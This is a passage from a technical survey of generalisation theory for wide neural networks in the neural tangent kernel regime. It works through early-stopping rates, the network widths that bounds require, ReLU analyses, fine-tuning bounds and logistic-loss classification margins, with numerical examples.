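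If f* lies in the RKHS, so that r = 1/2, the stopping time is of order n^(d/(2d−1)) and the squared error is of order n^(−d/(2d−1)). For d = 3 and n = 10,000, these orders are n^0.6 ≈ 250 and n^(−0.6) ≈ 0.004.

We got those two numbers by setting every constant to 1. For d = 3, the kernel's formula gives actual eigenvalues of 0.0625, 0.0833, 0.0273, 0.0023 and 0.00066 for degrees 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6. We use them to compute the sum of squared filters, Σ (1 − e^(−λ_j t))², which is the variance divided by σ²/n. The table compares this sum with the power law.

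| Training time t | Power law t^(2/3) | Sum of squared filters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 22 | 8.8 |
| 250 | 40 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 464 | 79 |

The power law overstates the noise by a factor of two to six. At t = 250 with σ = 0.5, the variance is 0.0003.

The constants matter even more for the bias. Suppose that f* has a mean square of 1, with 0.9 of it in a linear part and 0.1 in a harmonic of degree 4. At t = 250, the network has learned the linear part, but 32% of the mean square of the degree-4 part remains, so the excess risk is 0.032. The minimum is at about t = 1,700, where the excess risk is 0.0007. The exponent 0.6 describes how the stopping time should grow with n for the hardest targets in the class. It does not give the stopping time for a particular problem, so choosing t in practice requires the data. This target, for example, is so smooth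 that its best stopping time grows only like log n.

In high dimensions the exponent approaches 1/2. For d = 100 and n = 10,000 the formulas give t = 102 and an error of 0.0098. Dimension matters more than these values suggest, because the assumption that f* lies in the RKHS becomes stricter as d grows. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári note that this space contains the even functions on the sphere with about d/2 bounded derivatives, which means two derivatives for d = 3 and fifty for d = 100.

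### The critical radius

Power laws are convenient, but the balance between bias and variance does not depend on them. Yang and Li work with the critical radius ε_n. Its square is the critical value from the localisation argument, the smallest ε² for which σC(ε²) ≤ ε², where C is the localised complexity. The link to the stopping time appears when we set ε² = 1/t, square both sides and multiply by t:

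(σ²/n) Σ_j min(λ_j t, 1) ≤ 1/t.

The left side is the variance at time t, up to a constant, because a direction contributes fully once its eigenvalue exceeds 1/t. The right side is the bias of a target in the RKHS with norm about 1. The smallest ε corresponds to the largest t, so 1/ε_n² is the latest time at which the variance is no larger than the bias.

For the ReLU kernel on the sphere with d = 3, n = 10,000 and σ = 0.5, the eigenvalues above give t of about 890 and ε_n² of about 0.0011. If the kernel's eigenvalues instead fall exponentially, like e^(−j), training fits only about ln t directions by time t, so the balance is at t ln t = n/σ². For the same n and σ = 1, this gives t of about 1,400 and a squared error of about 0.0007, ignoring constants.

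Yang and Li bound the squared error of ReLU networks by a term of order ε_n². The bound holds at every step from a fixed fraction of a stopping time of order 1/ε_n² up to that time itself, which matches the flat minimum of the kernel curve. The theorem needs no assumption about how fast the eigenvalues fall, such as a power law. Earlier theorems with optimal rates assumed uniform inputs on the sphere or otherwise restricted the input distribution.

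When a power law holds, the rate follows as a special case. For a network with biases and inputs that fill a region of d-dimensional space, the eigenvalues fall like j^(−(d+1)/d) under mild conditions on the density. This is the law for the sphere with d + 1 in place of d, because a bias acts like an extra input that always equals 1. The squared error is then of order n^(−(d+1)/(2d+1)). The exponent is slightly smaller than the sphere's, 0.524 against 0.526 for d = 10, although Yang and Li describe the rate as slightly sharper. They state their eigenvalue results for d ≥ 4, so the d = 3 example here relies on the direct calculation.

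*Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression by Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Yang, 2025) proves the same ε_n² rate for inputs with any distribution on the unit sphere, including distributions with no density, which the theorem of Yang and Li excludes. Suppose the inputs have 100 coordinates but are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere of a three-dimensional subspace. The ReLU kernel depends only on x·x′, so its eigenvalues are those for d = 3. With r = 1/2, the error then shrinks like n^(−0.6) instead of n^(−0.5025), and the user does not have to find the subspace. The target must still lie in the RKHS.

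### Smoother targets

The critical radius does not give a faster rate for targets with r above 1/2, but the calculation with r and b does. That calculation also gives early stopping a faster rate than a ridge penalty when r is above 1. Ridge regression with penalty 1/t misses a fraction 1/(1 + λt) of the signal along each eigenfunction, which is about 1/(λt) where the eigenvalue is large. Its bias therefore cannot fall faster than t^(−2), however smooth the target is, and its rate stops improving at r = 1, which statisticians call saturation. Gradient descent misses only a fraction e^(−λt), so its rate keeps improving as r increases. For r = 2, b = 2/3 and n = 10,000, the best squared error is of order 0.0004 for gradient descent and 0.001 for ridge.

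An earlier result for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent saturated in the same way and was optimal only for r between 1/2 and 1. Nguyen and Mücke removed the upper limit on r.

*Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space by Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* takes another route to smooth targets. Its preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix before each step. The matrix is chosen so that, in the limit of large width, training follows a new kernel with the same eigenfunctions as the old one but with eigenvalues λ_j^(2r) in place of λ_j. A target with source exponent r for the old kernel lies exactly in the RKHS of the new one. The new eigenvalues fall 2r times as fast on a logarithmic scale, so the capacity exponent drops from b to b/(2r). The rate for targets in an RKHS, n^(−1/(1+b)), then becomes

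n^(−1/(1+b/(2r))) = n^(−2r/(2r+b)).

This is also the exponent for plain gradient descent. The formulas agree at r = 1 too, although the theorem for the preconditioned method starts at r = 3/2. The preconditioned method needs longer training because its eigenvalues are much smaller. For d = 5, r = 3/2 and n = 10,000, plain descent should stop at about t = 11 and the preconditioned version at about t = 1,400, ignoring constants, and both reach a squared error of about 0.0007.

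The paper presents its rate as sharper than those for plain gradient descent. It is sharper than the listed results for r = 1/2, which do not use the extra smoothness. Only one listed result, also for ReLU networks, does use the extra smoothness. The paper's rate has the same exponent as that result and improves on it by removing a factor log²(1/δ). The table shows how the paper's assumptions differ from those of Nguyen and Mücke.

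| | Plain descent, Nguyen and Mücke | Preconditioned descent |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Smooth | ReLU |
| Trained weights | Both layers and biases | Hidden layer, no biases |
| Inputs | Any distribution with capacity exponent b | Uniform on the sphere, d at least 5 |
| Labels | Bounded | Light-tailed noise |
| Smoothness of f* | 2r + b > 1 | r at least 3/2, and known before training |
| Extra inputs to build the matrix | None | More than n^(8r/(2r+b)) |

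In the example with d = 5, the last entry is about 4 × 10^12 synthetic inputs. The theorem shows that a different training method can change the kernel, but the method is impractical with that many inputs.

### Rougher targets

Many natural targets are too rough for the RKHS. A common weaker assumption is that f* is Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two inputs differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. The best possible squared error for Lipschitz functions of d variables is of order n^(−2/(2+d)). For n = 10,000, this rate is about 0.025 when d = 3 and 0.22 when d = 10.

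Kuzborskij and Szepesvári reach this rate with an argument that resembles the analysis of nearest-neighbour prediction. Let x′ be the training input closest to a new input x. The network's error at x is the sum of three differences:

f*(x) − f(x) = [f*(x) − f*(x′)] + [f*(x′) − f(x′)] + [f(x′) − f(x)].

The first bracket is small because f* is Lipschitz and x′ is close to x. The last is small for the same reason if the trained network is also Lipschitz. The mean squared distance from a new input to its nearest neighbour is of order n^(−2/(2+d)), which determines the rate. The middle bracket is the network's error at a training input.

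To show that the network is Lipschitz, they assume a smooth activation whose slope satisfies |σ′(z)| ≤ B|z|. The network's gradient with respect to the input is then at most

B M^(−1/2) Σ_m ‖b_m‖²,

for output weights of ±1. In a wide enough network with a small initialisation, this stays bounded throughout training. The ReLU violates the condition, since its slope jumps to 1 at zero.

Without label noise, there is no need to stop, because gradient descent can make the middle bracket as small as we like. The proof does not require f* to lie in the RKHS. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári estimate the training time as about n ln n, taking the smallest eigenvalue of K to be of order d/n. For fixed d, the eigenvalue falls faster than d/n as n grows, so training would take longer.

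With label noise, the middle bracket includes fitted noise, and they fall back on a kernel argument from 2007 by Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto. This requires f* to be Lipschitz and also to have r above 1/2, so most rough functions drop out. They stop at t = n^(1/(2r+2)), which is always earlier than n^(1/3), and the excess risk is of order

n^(−2/(2+d)) + n^(−(2r−1)/(2r+2)).

The second term is no larger than the first when r is at least 1/2 + 3/d. For smaller r it dominates, and at r = 1/2 it does not shrink. For r = 1, d = 3 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.125 at t = 10, whereas the calculation with r and b gives about 0.001 at t = 32. The bound is larger because its proof ignores how fast the eigenvalues fall, but it has the advantage that the stopping time depends on r and not on b or the noise level.

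Kuzborskij and Szepesvári's bound is not minimax optimal because of its second term. Yang and Li give the σ² in the bound as the reason, but the bound is on the population risk, which can never be below σ², and the excess risk does tend to zero.

El Khoury and colleagues allow both noisy labels and rough targets. In an appendix to their paper on bilevel least squares, they treat two-layer ReLU networks that have biases and train all their weights by gradient flow. The inputs have a bounded density on a bounded region of d-dimensional space, and the labels are bounded. In the notation used here, b = d/(d + 1), and the source exponent r satisfies 1/(2(d + 1)) < r ≤ 1. The stopping time is n^(1/(2r+b)), and the squared error is of order n^(−2r/(2r+b)), as in the kernel calculation. They start from a known theorem for kernel methods and prove that a sufficiently wide network stays close to the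 kernel predictor at every input.

The source exponent also corresponds to ordinary smoothness. If the inputs fill a ball or a cube, then for r up to 1/2 the source condition means that f* has r(d + 1) square-integrable derivatives. A target with q derivatives therefore has r = q/(d + 1), and the squared error becomes n^(−2q/(2q+d)), the classical rate for estimating such functions from noisy data. A Lipschitz function on a ball has one derivative in this sense, so a ReLU network reaches the Lipschitz rate n^(−2/(2+d)) under label noise, even though f* may lie outside the RKHS. Reaching this rate takes long training, because a rough target has much of its signal in directions with small eigenvalues. For d = 3 and n = 10,000, the stopping time is n^0.8, or about 1,600.

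The bound on the average error carries an extra factor of (ln n)⁴, which is about 7,200 for n = 10,000. With d = 2 and r = 1/2, the rate is n^(−0.6), and the rate times this factor falls below 1 only at about 500 million examples, even if the constant in front is 1. A version of the bound that holds with high probability doesn't have this factor, which appears because the average also counts the rare runs in which the network leaves the kernel regime. The theorem replaces the network's output by zero in those runs because nothing else limits its size.

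El Khoury and colleagues also tested the exponents on synthetic data with d = 2. Their targets had sharp points, such as ‖x − x₀‖^0.25, whose smoothness they could compute exactly. For three degrees of sharpness, the theory predicted that the errors would shrink like n^(−0.51), n^(−0.56) and n^(−0.59). The measured curves followed these slopes for sample sizes from 100 to 25,600. This supports the theory only indirectly, because the three predicted slopes are close together and the curves show how close the larger optimisation problem was to a solution, after subtracting an estimate of the part that does not depend on n.

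## How wide must the network be for these bounds to hold?

The stopping times in the previous section come from an analysis of a kernel method. They also apply to a network of M neurons if, at the stopping time, the network's predictions are about as close to the kernel method's as the kernel method's are to f*. Nguyen and Mücke (2023) worked out how large M must be for this to hold in two-layer networks with smooth activations.

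### From the network to the kernel

Suppose the network starts with output zero and trains for time t. Its linearisation is the function ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ_t − θ₀), which combines the trained weights with the gradients at initialisation. Kernel gradient descent is a separate predictor, trained on the same data for the same time with the kernel K_M of the untrained network. The root-mean-square distance between the trained network and f* is at most the sum of three errors:

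- the curvature error, between the network and its linearisation
- the drift error, between the linearisation and kernel gradient descent
- the kernel error, between kernel gradient descent and f*

Let B bound the distance of the weights from their initial values at all times up to t. The curvature error is then at most a constant times B³/√M. By Taylor's theorem, it is at most of order B² times the largest second derivative of the output with respect to the weights, and every second derivative contains the factor 1/√M. The third factor of B appears because both layers train. The second derivative with respect to b_m is proportional to the output weight a_m, which could grow from τ to τ + B if all the movement went into neuron m. With fixed output weights, the bound would be of order B²/√M.

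The drift error arises because the network follows its current gradients, while kernel gradient descent keeps using the initial ones. Each step adds two small terms to the difference: the curvature error at the training inputs, and the average, over the training examples, of the network's error on the label times the change in its gradient since initialisation, which is at most of order B²/√M. The labels contain noise that does not fade during training. If the noise on every example pushed in the same direction, the total could reach order tB²/√M. Since the noise has mean zero, averaging over n examples reduces the total by a factor of √n. But the current weights depend on the same noise, so Nguyen and Mücke bound the average for all weights within distance B at once, which multiplies the bound by d^(5/2). To cancel this factor, the width must grow like d⁵.

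The kernel error is the bias and variance from the previous section, plus the effect of using K_M instead of its infinite-width limit. For an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ, K_M replaces λ by an average over M random neurons. Each neuron contributes a number between 0 and κ², where κ² is an upper bound on K_M(x, x), so the average has a standard deviation of at most κ√(λ/M). This bound is small compared with λ only if M is much larger than κ²/λ. Training for time t uses eigenvalues down to about 1/t, so the width must be at least of order t. With κ = 1 and t = 100, the standard deviation for the eigenvalue 0.01 is at most 10% of that eigenvalue with 10,000 neurons and at most 100% with 100 neurons.

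Comparing the two kernels one pair of inputs at a time gives a squared error of order t⁴/M, which falls below 1/t only when M exceeds t⁵. Comparing them by eigenvalues is better because it measures the kernel's error relative to the eigenvalues that training uses.

### How far the weights travel by the stopping time

The width the network needs depends on the size of B. In the kernel regime, the average squared distance from initialisation has one part from f* and one from the label noise. The noise part is σ²/n times the sum over directions j of the squared filter divided by λ_j. The filter is at most λ_j t, so each term in the sum is at most t times the filter. The filters sum to about the effective dimension, which grows no faster than t^b. The noise part is therefore at most of order σ²t^(1+b)/n, which is t times the variance term in the excess risk. At the recommended stopping time,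 n equals t^(2r+b) up to constants, so this bound is of order t^(1−2r).

If f* lies in the RKHS, it contributes at most ‖f*‖² to the squared distance the weights travel. The noise contributes a term of order t^(1−2r), which is also bounded because 1 − 2r is then zero or negative, so the distance does not grow with t. If r is below 1/2, f* has too much signal in directions with small eigenvalues for its RKHS norm to be finite. The filter suppresses directions with eigenvalues well below 1/t, which limits the contribution from f* to R²t^(1−2r). Both contributions then grow at the same rate, and the distance is of order t^(1/2−r), or about 7 when r = 1/4 and t = 2,700.

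Nguyen and Mücke proved these orders for the actual network, with an extra factor of ln t. For r above 1/2 and large n, their bound is B = 160 ln t. The logarithm comes from the method of proof. In a direction with eigenvalue λ, the contribution from s steps earlier is ηλ(1 − ηλ)^s, which is at most about 1/(s + 1) for every λ. Summing these maxima over t steps gives about ln t, although for any single λ the contributions sum to at most 1. Earlier proofs that the weights stay close to initialisation required shrinking step sizes or exponentially many neurons.

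A larger M does not reduce B, because the smaller moves of more neurons add up to about the same total.

### The widths that follow

At the stopping time the excess risk is of order t^(−2r), so the curvature error may be as large as t^(−r). Requiring B³/√M ≤ t^(−r) gives

M ≥ B⁶ t^(2r).

For r at least 1/2, B is logarithmic and the required width is of order t^(2r). For r below 1/2, B⁶ is of order t^(3−6r) and the required width is of order t^(3−4r). These orders omit logarithms and powers of d. The table gives the widths for n = 10,000 and b = 2/3, with constants also omitted.

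| Source exponent r | Stopping time t | Excess risk | Width M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2,700 | 0.019 | 7,200,000 |
| 1/2 | 250 | 0.004 | 250 |
| 1 | 32 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.0004 | 2,700 |

For targets in the RKHS, the required width is of the order of the reciprocal of the excess risk, and never exceeds order n. A smoother target allows a more accurate prediction, and the network must be wide enough to preserve that accuracy. Rough targets outside the RKHS need wide networks because they require long training, during which the weights move far from their initial values.

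The omitted factors are large. For r = 1/2, d = 10 and t = 100, the width conditions contain the products d^(5/2) ln⁶t · t and d⁵ ln⁴t · t, which are about 300 million and 4.5 billion. Nguyen and Mücke note that a larger sample can reduce the power of d. The constant 160 in the distance bound B = 160 ln t has an even greater effect. At t = 100, B is 737, so B³/√M is below 0.1 only if the network has at least about 10^19 neurons.

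The kernel formula for the distance suggests that the width actually needed is much smaller. With n = 10,000, σ = 0.5, ‖f*‖ = 1 and K(x, x) at most 1, the average squared distance at t = 100 is at most 1.25. With B² = 1.25, B³/√M is 0.1 at about 200 neurons, if the constant in front is 1. The exponents in these theorems are therefore a better guide to how the width should scale than to how many neurons a particular problem needs.

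### The variance that the theorem leaves out

For a network whose weights stay within B, the bound that Nguyen and Mücke prove on the root-mean-square error has the form

C₁B³/√M + ε_t + C₂t^(−r),

where ε_t is a limit on the drift error that the user can make small by choosing a larger M. The constants C₁ and C₂ do not depend on n, M or t, and C₂t^(−r) carries a further factor log³(6/δ), where δ is the failure probability. No term grows with training to account for fitted noise. If the formula held for fixed n and every t, a wide enough network would keep improving for as long as it trained. With n = 10,000, r = 1/2 and b = 1, the last term squared would be about 0.0001 at t = 10,000, but the variance at that time is of the order of σ² itself.

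The formula has no separate variance term because it requires n to exceed some threshold n₀. In the theorem's statement, n₀ depends only on δ, but the thresholds in the proof increase with t. The proof also bounds the kernel error using an earlier theorem that applies at the stopping time t = n^(1/(2r+b)). At that time the variance and the squared bias are equal up to constants, so a single term can cover both. The formula is a guarantee for that stopping time, and someone with a fixed data set should not use it to decide whether to train longer.

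The sample sizes can also be very large. The result that B = 160 ln t requires

n ≥ (784 κ² log³(60/δ))^((2r+b)/(2r−1)).

For r = b = 1 and 95% confidence, this is more than 10^16 examples. The exponent tends to infinity as r falls to 1/2. At r = 1/2, the distance is still of order ln t, but with a larger constant.

### Comparing the widths

Nguyen and Mücke compare their result with three others that reach an excess risk of order n^(−1/2). E, Ma and Wu (2020) train only the output layer and assume restrictive conditions on the target. Nitanda and Suzuki (2020) use stochastic gradient descent and assume that f* lies in the RKHS. Braun, Kohler, Langer and Walk use a logistic activation and assume that the target is smooth in a sense defined by its Fourier transform. The table also includes the two stability results, whose widths of order t⁵ and t³ become n^(5/2) and n^(3/2) at t = √n. All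 entries omit constants, logarithms and powers of d.

| Result | Method | Width | Steps | Width for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and colleagues | Gradient flow | n | √n | 10,000 |
| Nitanda and Suzuki | Stochastic gradient descent | exp(n) | n | about 10^4343 |
| Braun and colleagues | Gradient descent | √n | n^(7/4) | 100 |
| Nguyen and Mücke | Gradient descent | √n | √n | 100 |
| Richards and Kuzborskij | Gradient descent | n^(5/2) | √n | 10^10 |
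| Lei and colleagues | Gradient descent | n^(3/2) | √n | 1,000,000 |

Braun and colleagues' bound needs as few neurons as Nguyen and Mücke's, but at n = 10,000 it requires about ten million training steps, compared with about a hundred for Nguyen and Mücke's. For gradient flow, the number of steps means the training time.

At t = 100, the kernel comparison thus needs a width of order 100 and the original stability analysis a width of order 10^10. Two differences between the proofs account for the gap. First, Richards and Kuzborskij bound the distance only by √t, which holds for any network, so B³/√M becomes t^(3/2)/√M. Second, this quantity is an error in the loss in their proof, so it must be below 1/t, which gives M ≥ t⁵. In the kernel comparison it is an error in the prediction, which the loss squares, so it only has to be below 1/√t. That change alone would reduce the width to t⁴. Also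 replacing √t with a distance bound that does not grow with t reduces it to t.

In exchange, the stability result requires no assumptions about eigenvalues or the initial weights. Its bound can also reflect an advantage of the real network over its linearisation, which the kernel comparison cannot do because it counts every departure from the kernel predictor as error.

### ReLU networks

Neither of these proofs covers the ReLU, whose slope changes abruptly when b_m·x changes sign. Suppose that a ReLU network has output weights of ±1 and standard normal initial weights, and that its weights move a total distance B. About 0.8DM neurons start with b_m·x within D of zero. In the worst case all the movement goes into these neurons, and each moves by about D and changes sign. The squared distance B² is then of order MD³, so D is of order (B²/M)^(1/3). Each of these neurons departs from its linearisation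 by about D/√M. Together they give a curvature error of order

D²√M = B^(4/3) M^(−1/6).

With B = 1 and 10,000 neurons, this error bound is about 0.2, compared with 0.01 for a smooth activation. Getting it below 1/√t requires a width of order t³, compared with t for a smooth activation. If the movement were spread evenly over the neurons, the error would be of order B²/√M, as for smooth activations, so a proof could give a tighter bound by also showing that no neuron moves much further than the others.

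El Khoury and colleagues require a width that is polynomial in n and ln n for their ReLU networks. Their argument works on an event in which four conditions hold:

- no initial weight exceeds √(3 ln M) in size
- only a small share of the neurons start close to a change of sign, whatever the input
- the initial kernel is within order √(ln M/M) of its limit on a fine grid of inputs
- the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix on the training inputs is above a floor that depends on n and δ

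The last condition reintroduces the smallest eigenvalue, even though training stops long before the network has fitted the corresponding direction. The lower bound on this eigenvalue decreases as n grows, so the network must be wider.

For deep ReLU networks, *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) gives a sufficient width that is polynomial in n, the depth and 1/δ, where δ is the failure probability. This is a stricter requirement in δ than in the theorem of Nguyen and Mücke, where the width depends on powers of log(1/δ). Reducing δ from 5% to 0.05% multiplies 1/δ by 100 but log(1/δ) by only about 2.5.

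### Why the width must grow with training time

All these guarantees fail if t grows while M stays fixed. Nguyen and Mücke prove the distance bound by induction over the training steps. They assume that the weights have stayed within B so far, deduce that the curvature and drift errors have been small, and conclude that the next step also ends within B. Over time t, the curvature errors at the training inputs can shift the weights by a total of order B³√(t/M). The induction requires this shift to be at most a fixed fraction of B, so M must be at least of order B⁴t. Once t exceeds order M/B⁴, the proof no longer bounds the distance, so it cannot bound the curvature error either.

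The full width conditions are stricter for some targets. Ignoring constants, 10,000 neurons are enough up to t = 10,000 for r = 1/2, but only up to t = 100 for r = 1 or r = 1/4. For r = 1/4 and n = 10,000, the recommended stopping time is t = 2,700, so the guarantee for a network with 10,000 neurons ends long before training should stop. This is a limit of the proof, and after t = 100 the real network may predict better or worse than the kernel method.

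Another kind of width condition covers all training times at once. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) shows that a width of order 1/λ_min² is sufficient for gradient descent to reach a global minimum of the training loss, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix. If that matrix is H, without the factor 1/n, and the inputs are uniform on the sphere in three dimensions, then the bounds of Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar for ReLU networks place λ_min between about n^(−2) and 1/n. For n = 10,000, the sufficient width is then between 10^8 and 10^16, whereas early stopping needs a width of order 250 at r = 1/2 under the smooth-activation formula.

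Other conditions of this kind are similarly demanding. Li and colleagues describe a result that requires the square root of the number of parameters to exceed n, which for n = 10,000 means more than 100 million parameters. They also report that Cao and Gu's 2019 analysis of stochastic gradient descent assumed a width of order n⁷, although in classification a width polylogarithmic in n can be enough. A network that meets a condition for all training times will follow its kernel until it fits every label, including the noise, so such a condition guarantees successful training but not a small excess risk.

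### Keeping the drift as a term in the bound

The theorems above make the drift error negligible by requiring a large M. Someone who already has a network of a given width needs to know instead how the drift changes the stopping time. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, keep the drift in the bound. They study fine-tuning, in which a language model that has already trained on a large body of text trains further on a smaller data set for a specific task. Their bound on the mean squared error at the training inputs is

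bias + variance + drift,

where the drift comes from the change in the kernel during training. For times up to a limit T_max, which they compute from the kernel's eigenvalues and the noise level, bias and variance together are at most C/t for a constant C. The limit on the drift never decreases with t. The recommended time minimises C/t plus that limit, over all t up to T_max.

This moves the stopping time earlier in narrower networks. For example, suppose that C = 1, T_max = 100, and the drift is as large as the t⁴/M in the entry-by-entry comparison of kernels. The sum 1/t + t⁴/M is then smallest at t = (M/4)^(1/5), which is about 12 for a million neurons and 76 for 10^10. For 10^12 neurons it exceeds T_max, so the drift no longer affects the stopping time. A tighter bound on the drift would allow much longer training at the same width.

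When training starts from pretrained weights, the target in the kernel calculation is the difference between the desired function and the pretrained model, which Sun and Raskutti assume lies in the RKHS. A smaller norm of this difference lowers T_max, because there is less signal to fit before noise dominates. They suggest that this and the growing drift explain why two to five passes over the data are often enough in fine-tuning. Their theorem gives an excess risk of order n^(−1/2) for sufficiently wide models, but it does not specify how the required width depends on n or t.

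Their proof assumes that pretraining took place in the kernel regime, so that the pretrained weights are still close to some random starting point. This lets them transfer the stability of the kernel from random to pretrained weights. The assumption is doubtful for a model such as GPT-Neo, which they use in their experiments and which was trained on 825 GiB of text. The experiments test a different prediction, that tasks whose kernel eigenvalues fall faster need fewer examples. The ordering of the tasks agreed with this prediction, but the estimated decay exponents of the three regression tasks were all between 0.54 and 0.60.

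*Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) used the same approach earlier to measure how much a prediction depends on each input variable. Retraining a network from scratch without each variable takes a lot of computation, so the method continues training from the full model and stops early. Its guarantees cover any iterative method whose updates are kernel steps, including the training of networks of large but finite width. Both papers build on the stopping rule of Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, which has no drift term because its kernel is fixed.

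## What changes when the task is classification?

In binary classification every label y is +1 or −1, and a network predicts the sign of its output f(x). Training usually minimises the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z = y f(x) is positive when the prediction is right. The loss is 0.69 at z = 0, 0.007 at z = 5 and 5.0 at z = −5, and it never reaches zero. Training with squared loss settles once the outputs equal the labels, but with the logistic loss a network that classifies every training example correctly can always lower its loss by making its outputs larger. No finite weights minimise the loss, so the weights grow without limit as training continues.

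The drift is slow because the slope of the logistic loss shrinks along with the loss. The slope at z has size 1/(1 + e^z), which never exceeds the loss. When the loss on an example is 0.01, the slope is also about 0.01, whereas a squared loss (f − y)²/2 of 0.01 has a slope of 0.14. For a ReLU network with inputs of length 1 and only the hidden layer trained, the gradient of the output has length at most 1. The speed of the weights is therefore at most the training loss, and the distance they travel is at most the integral of that loss over time. If the loss falls like 1/t, the distance grows at most like ln t.

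For a single training example in the kernel regime, with K(x, x) = 1/2 and an initial output of zero, the signed output z under gradient flow satisfies z + e^z = 1 + t/2. It is 3.9 at t = 100 and 8.5 at t = 10,000. Training a hundred times longer roughly doubles the distance the weights have moved, from 5.4 to 12.0.

### The NTK margin

How fast the loss falls depends on how easily the network's gradient features separate the two classes. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, measure this with the NTK margin γ. It is the largest number for which some direction U of length 1 in weight space satisfies

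y ∇f(x; θ₀)·U ≥ γ

for every example (x, y) that the distribution can produce. Moving the weights a distance D along U then raises every signed output by at least Dγ in the linear model. Ji and Telgarsky define the margin in the infinite-width limit and allow no neuron more than its even share, M^(−1/2), of the length of U.

If a linear classifier on the raw inputs separates the classes with margin γ₀, then γ is at least γ₀/2, because a random ReLU neuron is active on half of all inputs. The examples below use γ = 0.25, which corresponds to γ₀ = 0.5. The noisy XOR distribution is harder. One of the first two coordinates is zero, the label depends only on which one, and the other d − 2 coordinates are random signs. No linear classifier on the raw inputs can separate these classes, but Ji and Telgarsky showed that γ is at least 1/(60d).

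The margin is very small when the labels are random. The smallest signed output along U is at most the average signed output, which is at most the length of the vector (1/n) Σ y_i ∇f(x_i; θ₀). For random labels and the ReLU kernel, this length has mean square 1/(2n), so with 1,000 examples the margin is typically no more than about 0.02.

The margin γ is also related to yᵀH⁻¹y, the smallest squared RKHS norm of a function that fits all the labels, which appears in the bound of Arora and colleagues. Rescaling that function to norm 1 makes every signed output equal to 1/√(yᵀH⁻¹y), so on a given training set 1/γ² is at most yᵀH⁻¹y, if we drop the limit on each neuron's share. It can be smaller because a classifier only has to push outputs past a threshold, without matching every label exactly.

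### A good network nearby

Now consider the weights u = θ₀ + (ln t/γ)U. If the initial output is zero, the linear model at u has signed outputs of at least ln t, so its loss is at most e^(−ln t) = 1/t. The convexity argument from the stability proofs compares gradient descent with any fixed reference point. Using u as that point gives

average training loss up to time t ≤ 1/t + (ln t)²/(2γ²t).

If the step size is small enough, the loss falls at every step, so the same bound holds for the final loss. The table gives the value of this bound for γ = 0.25. It also shows the distance from θ₀ to u next to the limit √(t L(θ₀)), which holds for any network.

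| Training time t | Distance to u, ln t/γ | Limit for any network | Bound on training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 | 26 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 37 | 83 | 0.068 |
| 100,000 | 46 | 263 | 0.011 |

The same argument bounds how far the weights move. Their squared distance to u can grow by at most 2tL(u) ≤ 2 over all of training, so they stay within about 2 ln t/γ of their starting point.

The loss of a real ReLU network is not convex, but the network's output equals the inner product of its weights with its current gradient. Ji and Telgarsky use this to treat the network at every moment as a linear model in its current features. The argument works if u still classifies well with those features, which requires that few neurons have switched on or off. Earlier proofs bounded each neuron's movement with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which introduces a factor of √t and so requires a width that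 is a power of n. Ji and Telgarsky instead bound the movement by the accumulated loss, which grows only logarithmically.

A second property of the logistic loss reduces the width needed. Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) point out in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* that changing an output by τ multiplies the loss by at most e^τ. If the real network differs from its linear model by 0.1, a loss of 0.001 becomes at most about 0.0011. With squared loss, the same difference gives a loss of 0.005 if the linear model's output equals the label. A fixed linearisation accuracy is therefore enough for classification as long as the loss is heading to zero, whereas regression needs the linearisation to be as accurate as the final prediction.

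The resulting width is polylogarithmic in n, meaning it grows like a power of ln n, but the constants are large. For γ = 0.25, n = 10,000, a target training loss of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the theorem of Ji and Telgarsky requires about 6 × 10^11 neurons. Ten times as many examples raise that number by only 7%.

### From 1/(γ²√n) to 1/(γ²n)

Ji and Telgarsky then bounded the test error with Rademacher complexity. Ignoring logarithms, each neuron moves at most order 1/(γ²√M) during training. The set of networks whose neurons all stay within that distance of their starting weights includes networks at a total distance of order 1/γ² from initialisation. The probability of misclassifying a new example is therefore at most of order 1/(γ²√n). With the theorem's constants and γ = 0.25, the main term of the bound is 29 at n = 10,000 and falls to 0.1 only at about 1.2 billion examples.

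For stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, an earlier result bounds the error averaged over all steps by order 1/(γ²n). The network has not seen an example before the step that uses it, so the loss on that example is an unbiased estimate of the population risk at that step, and there is no generalisation gap to bound.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks*, reached the same rate for ordinary gradient descent in two steps. The first step uses the smoothness of the loss to square the complexity term when the training loss is nearly zero, which changes it from 1/(γ²√n) to 1/(γ⁴n). Ji and Telgarsky had noted this possibility. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers the bound from 0.16 to 0.026 for γ = 0.25 and n = 10,000.

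The second step reduces the complexity from 1/(γ²√n) to 1/(γ√n) by counting the ReLU neurons that can switch on or off. With C = (ln t/γ)², the total distance to the reference point is at most of order √C, and no neuron moves further than R, which is of order C/√M. So at most about a 0.8R fraction of the neurons can switch at a given training input.

For every other pair of neuron and example, the neuron stays on or off throughout the ball, so the change in its output is exactly linear in its weights. Together, these pairs behave like a linear model with complexity equal to the total distance divided by √n, or √C/√n. The pairs that can switch are not linear, and Lei and colleagues bound them crudely, one neuron at a time, by about C√(0.8R)/√n. Because there are few of these pairs, a width of order C⁴ makes their contribution no larger than that of the linear pairs.

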